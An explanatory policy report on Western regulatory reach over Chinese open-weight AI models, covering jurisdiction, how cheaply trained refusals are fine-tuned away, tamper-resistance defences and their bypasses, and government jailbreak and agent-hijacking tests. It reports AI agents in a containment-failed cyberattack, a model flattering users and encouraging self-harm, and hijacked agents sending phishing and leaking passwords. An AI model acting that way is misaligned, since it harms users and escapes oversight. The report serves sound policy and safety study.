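# Can Western Regulators Govern Chinese Open-Weight AI Models?

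## Open weights and what it takes to enforce a law

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. With a closed model, the company that trained it (the developer) keeps the parameters and sells access. Chinese companies now lead in open models. In almost every month of 2026, the largest and most capable one came from a Chinese lab, according to findings from the download site Hugging Face reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026).

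European and American officials worry that these models will help hackers, send sensitive data to Beijing or spread Chinese censorship. How much Western law can do about these risks depends on how well a model's safeguards hold up against attacks and whether a government can make anyone who controls the model obey the law. People often treat these two issues as one.

### What a downloaded copy allows

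*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes weights as the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. To run a model, a program loads the weights into memory, converts the user's text into numbers, and passes those numbers through successive layers of multiplication to get a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. None of this requires the developer's involvement or even an internet connection.

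Running an open-weight model does require hardware. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that made headlines in early 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, so the model needs a server full of specialised chips. A model with 8 billion parameters, however, fits on a good laptop. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a statistical survey of open language models, found that models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads.

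Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can duplicate it, keep it forever and change it. They usually change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on their own data. The result is called a derivative, and its maker can give it a new name. For example, Thomson Reuters built its model Thomson-1 on Snowdon, its own adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen. Thomson Reuters was open about this, but a company doesn't have to be. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that renamed models end up in other products without any disclosure of their origin, and that they are far harder to trace than telecom equipment. Anyone with a copy can also train a model to stop refusing requests.

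With a hosted service, by contrast, the weights stay on the operator's computers, and the user sends in text and gets text back. The operator can read the requests, swap in corrected weights overnight, put a filter in front of the model, close an account or cut off a whole country. In the summer of 2026, the American government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, on national security grounds. It could do this because every foreign user depended on Anthropic's service for every answer.

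The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. Moonshot cannot see who runs a downloaded copy or what they ask it, and it cannot turn the copy off. It can publish a better version and hope that people switch to it. Sharma notes that the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, but Moonshot can enforce this only by finding a company that has broken the licence and taking it to court.

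Many people use open weights without downloading them, through a host, a company that has the files and runs the model for paying customers. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hosts and to developers' own services, went from 78 providers to 131 in the year to November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). A host can fix, filter or withdraw the copy it runs, but has no more power than Moonshot over anyone else's copy. A Western user may therefore get the same Chinese model from the developer's own service, an American host or a computer in the user's own building, and a regulator has to deal with a different party in each case.

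### The developers and their Western users

Four companies come up again and again:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company in Hangzhou, publishes the Qwen family, which has more than 460 models.
- DeepSeek, a start-up also in Hangzhou, releases large models and sells access to them through its own service.
- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and independent measures put K3 within one generation of the American frontier.
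- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models and is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence.

They are typical of the Chinese industry. Most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the top American ones (Quartz, 2026).

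How many Westerners use them is harder to pin down than the headlines suggest, because each of the popular figures measures something else.

Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. They also found that 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Chinese models. But a "download" is any request to Hugging Face for a model file. Automated test systems that fetch the same small model every night therefore inflate the count, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to 50,000 employees adds only one. The regional totals are also based on where developers have their headquarters, so they don't show how many of the people downloading Qwen were in the United States or Europe.

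Alibaba's own figure is even higher. The company told reporters that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to an August article, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Lambert and Brand had measured 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, a rate that would give a little over 900 million in six months. Growth, a longer list of models, or other download sites may explain part of the gap, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

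Token counts are a better guide to actual use. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens worldwide in the week to 22 November 2026, and that the six Chinese models among its top nine accounted for 111 trillion. Among American companies, CNBC's figures in the Quartz article put the Chinese share above 30 per cent in every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. Later in July, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60 per cent. Either use jumped within weeks or the two outlets counted differently.

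But OpenRouter's data cover only part of the market, leaving out the developers' own services, the big clouds and every privately run copy. Token counts also give more weight to software agents, which repeatedly reread their own work. An average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a person's. Open-weight models from all countries handled 78 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models still take nearly three quarters of spending there.

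The shift looks smaller still when measured by the share of firms. Ramp, which tracks AI spending across its business customers, found that 6.1 per cent of those that buy AI paid for a platform serving open models in July 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Anthropic alone had 43.5 per cent. The 6.1 per cent includes firms that use only non-Chinese open models and excludes any that run free weights on servers they already own.

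In August 2025 the consultancy Artificial Analysis reported that 87 per cent of EU respondents and 71 per cent of American respondents to its survey were willing to use Chinese models. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports that more than half of respondents in both places would do so only on infrastructure outside China. Open weights make that condition easy to meet, and the developer is then no longer involved in running the model.

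Chinese models handle a great deal of American traffic on one marketplace, and a modest number of firms pay for platforms that offer them. Nobody has a good count of the copies on private machines, which is the figure a regulator would most want. The House committees spent seven months on the question, with documents and briefings from three American companies, and concluded that much of the use is hard to track.

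### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three parts. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to subject someone to a court or similar proceeding. Jurisdiction to enforce is the ability to "induce or compel compliance or to punish noncompliance", as the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) puts it. Customary international law (the practice that states follow because they think the law obliges them to) sets different limits on each, as Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) explains. That piece defends the Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of the subject by American scholars.

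A state may make law for people, property and conduct on its own territory, and also for conduct outside it that has a substantial effect within it. Both grounds come from the Restatement, and H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a page in an online casebook, quotes them. A company in Hangzhou that offers a model to people in France can hardly object if French or European law applies to it, and the EU's AI Act does cover foreign developers.

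The power to adjudicate also extends fairly far. If the company ignores the summons, the court or agency can issue a default decision without it, perhaps with a fine.

After imposing a fine, a regulator has to collect it. The textbook chapter *International Law* explains that if a judgment goes unpaid, a sheriff or marshal seizes the debtor's assets, armed if necessary. A German bailiff can do this in Munich but not in Hangzhou, because a state may not use its police powers on another state's territory without that state's consent. Courts also generally don't collect fines for foreign regulators. The company can therefore ignore the fine even if the rule is valid and the decision lawful.

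This is why a regulator with a foreign target looks for people, property or companies within its own jurisdiction. The simplest option is to seize assets, such as a local bank account or data centre. A court can also summon the developer's local staff and punish them if they refuse. Governments can apply pressure indirectly by forbidding their own companies to buy from the developer, which may decide that complying costs less than losing those customers. The last option is to go through the intermediaries between the developer and its users, such as app stores, payment firms, cloud companies and download sites, which have local offices that the regulator can act against.

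Chinese developers differ a good deal in how much of this they expose. A Western regulator has almost no leverage over one that publishes weights but has no sales or staff abroad. But free weights are often part of a larger business. In August 2026, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to have them host K3 in exchange for up to 30 per cent of the resulting revenue, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarises. Such a deal would route Moonshot's American income through three companies that must obey American orders.

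Even then, regulators have a hold only on the developer's future income and future versions. If Washington ordered Hugging Face to take down every Kimi page, new users would have to look elsewhere, for example on ModelScope, a Chinese site that distributes the same kind of files. Existing users could keep running the copies they had already downloaded.

A user who runs a private copy in Texas or Bavaria is the easiest party for the law to bind. The person, the machine and the conduct are all within the regulator's territory, so all three kinds of jurisdiction apply in full, but the regulator does not know that the copy exists.

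### Robustness and reach

Safety robustness is how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat or remove them. It depends on the model and whatever its operator has built around it, and testers can measure it without considering the law. Regulatory reach is a government's practical power to make a party that controls the model obey a rule. It depends on where people, money and machines are. Four cases show how the two can vary independently.

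| Case | Who could repair a fault | Whom a Western regulator could order to act |
|---|---|---|
| American closed model | The developer, for every user at once | The developer: Washington directly, European regulators through its business in Europe |
| American open-weight model | The developer, in new releases only; each holder, for their own copy | The developer, about new releases; hosts and users whom the regulator can identify |
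| Chinese model used through its developer's service | The developer, for every user at once | The developer on paper; in practice often only local app stores, customers and payment firms, which can cut the service off but cannot repair it |
| Chinese open-weight model on a user's own machines | The user, for that copy; the developer, in new releases only | The user, if the regulator has authority there and knows about the copy |

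Who can fix a model depends on whether its weights have been released, regardless of the developer's nationality. Meta cannot recall old copies of its open model Llama, and neither can Alibaba recall old copies of Qwen. Nationality does affect whether a regulator can give the developer orders. An American regulator can at least tell Meta what to do about its next release, but it cannot do the same with Alibaba unless Alibaba has something to lose in America.

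People tend to misjudge the third case, a Chinese developer's own service. It is as easy to repair as any American chatbot, but the only party able to repair it is in China. A Western government can usually block such a service sooner than it can get it improved.

The American government's ability to enforce a law on an open-weight model depends on who runs the model and where. If Kimi K3 is on an American cloud, the government can order the cloud company to add a filter or stop serving the model. If a laboratory in Boston runs it on its own server, only the laboratory can comply. If the server is in a country that ignores American requests, nobody will. The weights are identical in all three places, so whatever training put into them is equally robust.

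A model can therefore be robust and still be entirely beyond Western regulators' control. For example, a Chinese developer could remove every text on pathogen engineering from its training data, so that the published model lacks the knowledge and no prompt can elicit it. The model might then be safer than its American rivals on that one danger. But Western regulators would have played no part in the decision, and they could not stop the developer from reversing it in the next version.

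Conversely, a weak model can be within regulators' reach. If an American company sells a closed chatbot that anyone with patience can talk into giving out dangerous instructions, the model is not robust, but regulators can find and penalize the company, and the company can change the model for every user the same day. Reach did not prevent the trouble at OpenAI in 2026 either. According to an independent review that Nolan cites, roughly 700 AI agents took part in a seven-day cyberattack on Hugging Face involving OpenAI's models. Containment failed, and no outsider had to strip any safeguards. American authorities could have given OpenAI orders on any day of that week, had they known.

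## Why safeguards in published weights can be removed

Developers protect a model in two layers. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights. Training has taught the model to refuse certain requests or left it without knowledge of certain subjects. System-level safeguards are the filters, identity checks and monitoring that an operator adds when running the model.

If someone asks a closed chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a filter may block the question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the model may refuse. If the model answers anyway, another filter can stop the reply, and the operator can close the account. Someone who asks the same question of a downloaded model on their own server has only the refusal to get past.

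Testers can switch off one of the two layers and leave the other on. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, measured the full capabilities of closed American models with their system-level safeguards off and their trained refusals still active. A Chinese model's safeguards depend partly on who runs it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, and warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

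### System-level safeguards after release

Monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model. Developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by AISI, the British government's testing body. They also lose the ability to label AI-generated content reliably. A company that serves a model can add a hidden watermark to all its output, but someone with a private copy can leave the watermark out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that this makes it harder to trace disinformation and to enforce rules against it. Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly.

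A new operator can rebuild this layer, and some developers help by publishing a filter along with the model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard. Anyone with the weights can easily disable such a filter. Tse and colleagues still think a filter is worth supplying, because it prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated users and gives honest companies something to build on. Operators will therefore restore the protection if they want it or the law can make them install it. An American cloud company is more likely to do so than a ransomware gang, because it has customers and regulators to worry about.

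Cyber defenders sometimes need a model without filters. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the evidence contained real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A rule requiring filters on every copy would need an exception for this kind of work.

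### How refusals come undone

A model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it processes an enormous quantity of text. It learns to refuse requests later, in a much shorter round of training that leaves this knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier paper that likens such late changes to a "wrapper" around the model's abilities. More training can undo the refusals without teaching the model any biology or hacking.

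This is why removal is cheap. The House committees investigating American companies' use of Chinese models put the cost at a few thousand dollars of compute. Some researchers have managed it for less. In an April 2026 evaluation, a team from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions found that an expert could cut the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on standard tests from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. It took about ten hours and less than $500 of compute, according to an account of the paper in *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*

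Running the largest models still takes expensive hardware, and modifying them takes skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will have neither the ability nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But once one person removes them and publishes the result, everyone else can download the modified model like any other. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models already exist with their safeguards deliberately disabled.

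A Department of Homeland Security research centre reported in a closed-door demonstration for Congress that extremists were increasingly turning to "uncensored" models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The committee's statement includes no figures or information about which countries' models the extremists used.

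A model's refusals can be removed without making it less capable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the refusals from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks held up. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

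Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for resistance to modification, notes that even harmless fine-tuning can destabilise them. For example, a hospital that adapts an open model to its own paperwork could end up with weaker safeguards.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is the wrong approach. Many developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used these services to break safeguards too. In a 2024 experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to compromise a closed OpenAI model, for less than $0.20.

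The paper is right that the weakness isn't unique to open models. But a company that sells fine-tuning still holds the modified copy. It can inspect the customer's training data (though a clever attacker may disguise it), filter what the model produces, and delete the copy if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes its weights can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's server. The experiment is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services as well, but it doesn't show that they are as risky as published weights.

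### Safeguards designed to survive modification

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how many training steps it withstands. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights shift slightly. According to Casper and colleagues, standard methods for making models refuse requests or forget dangerous material have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps.

One response is tamper-resistant training, which prepares the model for an attack before release. A method called TAR repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the model still tends to refuse harmful requests afterwards. Another, SEAM, links harmful and harmless abilities so that training the model to do harm also damages its general performance. An attacker would then have a model that complies with harmful requests but is not much use.

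Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of hostile examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them, and that those that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) bypassed both TAR and SEAM with well-known attacks that require no further training, raising success rates from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. They tested fairly small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, but their explanation that the defences suppress answers without removing the underlying knowledge should apply to larger models too.

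The alternative is to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They searched the training text for suspicious terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strictest version of their filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training text. A milder version used a small AI classifier to pick out the harmless flagged documents, which were put back during the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

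They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on biology questions that were related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The filtered models did no better than chance when they weren't shown a list of possible answers, but they did as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

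This is the best result in the field, but 10,000 steps is still not many. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. Casper and colleagues think that even an attack of thousands of steps might cost only tens of dollars. Good training data may be the bigger obstacle. The experiment's biology documents and test questions come from a larger collection, spanning several subjects, that cost more than $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars, though nobody has measured this properly.

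The defence failed when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. A model connected to a search engine could presumably find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text.

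How much this matters in practice is unclear. If a search engine can find the passage, a person can read it without the model's help. But experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and a model trained on the subject may have the same advantage over one that wasn't. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering training data can remove precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it does little to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking knowledge is especially hard to filter, because attackers and defenders rely on much of the same information. Removing everything useful to an attacker might leave a model that couldn't help anyone secure a network.

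OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some of the relevant training data doesn't keep a model from learning a subject. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, probably because half of a large biology collection is still enough to learn from.

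A newer idea from Anthropic is to keep the knowledge but confine selected capabilities to separate modules during pretraining, then withhold those modules from the public release. Tse and colleagues note that this July 2026 work has been shown only at small scale. If it can be scaled up, a company could keep a full version for vetted customers and publish one without the dangerous capabilities.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

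Users can remove the guardrails from Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, and from American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, says that open-weight models "lack guardrails". That isn't quite right, since GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests.

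Developers of open models have typically reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, but this is little evidence of how it will behave after someone modifies it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, however, OpenAI modified the model as an attacker might and tested the result.

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled adversary who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on modifying one. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser for the biology work and 264 security puzzles for hacking practice. They compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating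 known biological threats.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two scored about the same. The extra training barely improved the modified model's hacking, and without hints it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after the extra training. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

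OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test was demanding, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported anything similar before release. The result is now dated, because Wallace and colleagues attributed many of the hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, and newer models have improved in these areas. By July 2026, AISI judged the best open models to be only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

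OpenAI's comparison with other open models can also allow total risk to keep rising, because each new release can look acceptable when it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms as well.

### What a law could require before publication

A law demanding safeguards that nobody can remove would make little sense, because nobody knows how to build them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls existing attempts "early-stage and technically demanding" and adds that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse).

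A law could require the developer to find out what the model can do without its safeguards. Testers would need the full weights before publication, and enough time and computing power to make a serious attempt at removing the safeguards. Testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on how easy a model is to misuse, as CAISI says of its own results. The decision to publish would then depend on how dangerous the model was without its safeguards.

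Z.ai has endorsed much of this on paper, but the framework by Tse and colleagues is voluntary. It treats worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. Under the framework, developers should also be more cautious about a dangerous capability in an open model than in a closed one, and should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. Models well below the frontier would need only lighter checks, which matters because few universities or start-ups could afford a test like OpenAI's.

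A law could also require staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through its own service or to vetted testers and publishes the weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. If serious misuse appears before the weights are published, the developer can still add a filter or decide not to publish them.

Developers have to filter training data before pretraining begins. A developer that discovers afterward that its model has learned too much about pathogens may have to train it again from the beginning. A rule that applied only at release would come too late to affect the choice of data, so lawmakers would need to ask for a filtering plan before the main training run. They could also ask what the developer removed and how well the filtering worked, since published model descriptions often leave this out.

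Developers would have an incentive to prepare their models for any fixed test. Defences that stop one kind of attack often fail against another, so a model could pass the test and still be vulnerable to an attack that regulators hadn't tried. Regulators would need to keep updating the attacks they use, and even then a pass would not prove that the model was safe.

After a model is published, regulators can still slow its spread through orders to hosts and download sites. These orders don't affect copies people already have, and some of those people will have downloaded the model because nobody controls it.

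In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If someone found an equally serious fault in that model, no court order could recall copies already downloaded or restore a refusal that an owner had trained out of a copy.

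## What government tests found in Chinese models

CAISI and AISI, the American and British testing bodies, have tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Others measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak. The two bodies also test for agent hijacking by letting a model handle someone's email and calendar, hiding an instruction in one of the messages, and checking whether the model follows it.

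A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and the failures harm different people. The victim of a hijacked agent is usually the company that installed it, so the company has good reason to choose a model that resists hijacking. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim is someone else, and the criminal will choose the model that most readily complies with such requests.

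### DeepSeek in 2025

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the first widely reported test on 31 January 2025. They tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and it complied with all of them, including requests for help with cybercrime, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 per cent.

CAISI followed in September 2025 with a much larger evaluation, comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

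The security results were worse. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, yet agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over their users' passwords. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents followed such instructions, since it would be the same for rates of 12 and 1 per cent as for rates of 60 and 5 per cent.

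With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the American models, so the gap doesn't depend on a single model or request.

These results are the main source of the belief that Chinese models are less safe. They cover one company's models from 2025, however.

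### Measuring the gap in capability

CAISI's next two evaluations contained little about safety. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, and found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI scored both models at 40 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 73.5 per cent. CAISI published results on capability and censorship but none on jailbreaks or hijacking.

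In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. The estimate uses item response theory, a method from human exams that scores students and questions on the same scale. Each model *i* has an ability θ*i* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*j*, and the model's probability of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*i* − δ*j*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into points so that every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as good, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

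CAISI measures the gap in months by finding when American models reached the same score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models that were only two months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers had never seen. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public questions, or V4 Pro may be weaker at long programming jobs.

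AISI concentrated on hacking. In July 2026 it reported results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in websites and breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

| Chinese model | Test | American model with similar results | Gap |
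|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The gap between Chinese and American AI depends on the test. The two governments agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, but the gap looks larger in tests that cover more subjects or require longer plans. AISI had measured a hacking gap of six to ten months for open-weight models in 2025.

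AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Price matters as well, since an attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but someone with $85 could run it about 70 times.

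### GLM-5.2's mixed results

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment a month later. This time it tested safeguards in detail.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, including sabotage, evading security software, and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Each request stated a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported results for the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

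CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 similar work without the criminal framing, using ten tasks from ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built this benchmark around flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

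Z.ai had apparently trained GLM-5.2 to recognise requests that sound criminal, which a criminal can easily get around by leaving out the motive. But a model that refused all exploit work would be of little use to security researchers, who build exploits to find out which flaws are serious. The task doesn't show whether the user is a researcher or a criminal. A company running a closed model can check a customer's identity before allowing such work, but with a downloaded model, the only evidence about the user is the conversation.

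In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.2 would be more useful than the American models to someone planning an attack.

GLM-5.2 did best in the hijacking test. CAISI built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. It used a trial round to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks against each model, as a competent attacker would. No attack hijacked GLM-5.2 in the final test.

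CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This small test covered one malicious task, one hiding place and five runs.

GLM-5.2 was still well behind at exploiting software flaws. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit, from crashing the program to taking control of it. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent, against 38 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

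AISI similarly found that safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. V4 Pro sometimes refused, mostly when asked to figure out how a compiled program worked, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026. The two governments tested it together and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the governments could run, so they based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

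Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In 41 tasks, K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any program on the target's machine. The leading models averaged 20 successes.

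GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in the same comparison but 21 per cent in CAISI's own assessment. A difference of a few points between models may therefore mean little unless the same team tested both in the same way.

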